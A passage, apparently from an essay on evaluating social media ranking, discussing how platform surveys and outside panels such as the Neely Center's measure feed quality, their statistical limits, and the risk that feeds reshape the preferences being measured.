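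In each round, a platform has to interrupt more people and ask about some randomly chosen posts as well as those that now rank highly. Collecting new answers to the same question also doesn't fix any fault in the question. That problem couldn't arise in these experiments, because a larger model's scores were the truth by definition.

Outside panels, such as the Neely Center's, are the hardest for a company to optimize for, since it doesn't hold the individual answers or choose the questions. But they cost money and miss small changes. With separate samples of 1,000 users, a figure of around 30 percent has to move by about four percentage points before the change can be distinguished from chance, and the gains in the platforms' tests are far smaller. Outsiders also can't use a panel to trace a change to a particular ranking decision unless the company lets them compare randomly assigned versions.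 Even a perfect panel's results would be hard to interpret if feeds change the preferences being measured, because people might come to approve of a feed that they would have rejected before using it.
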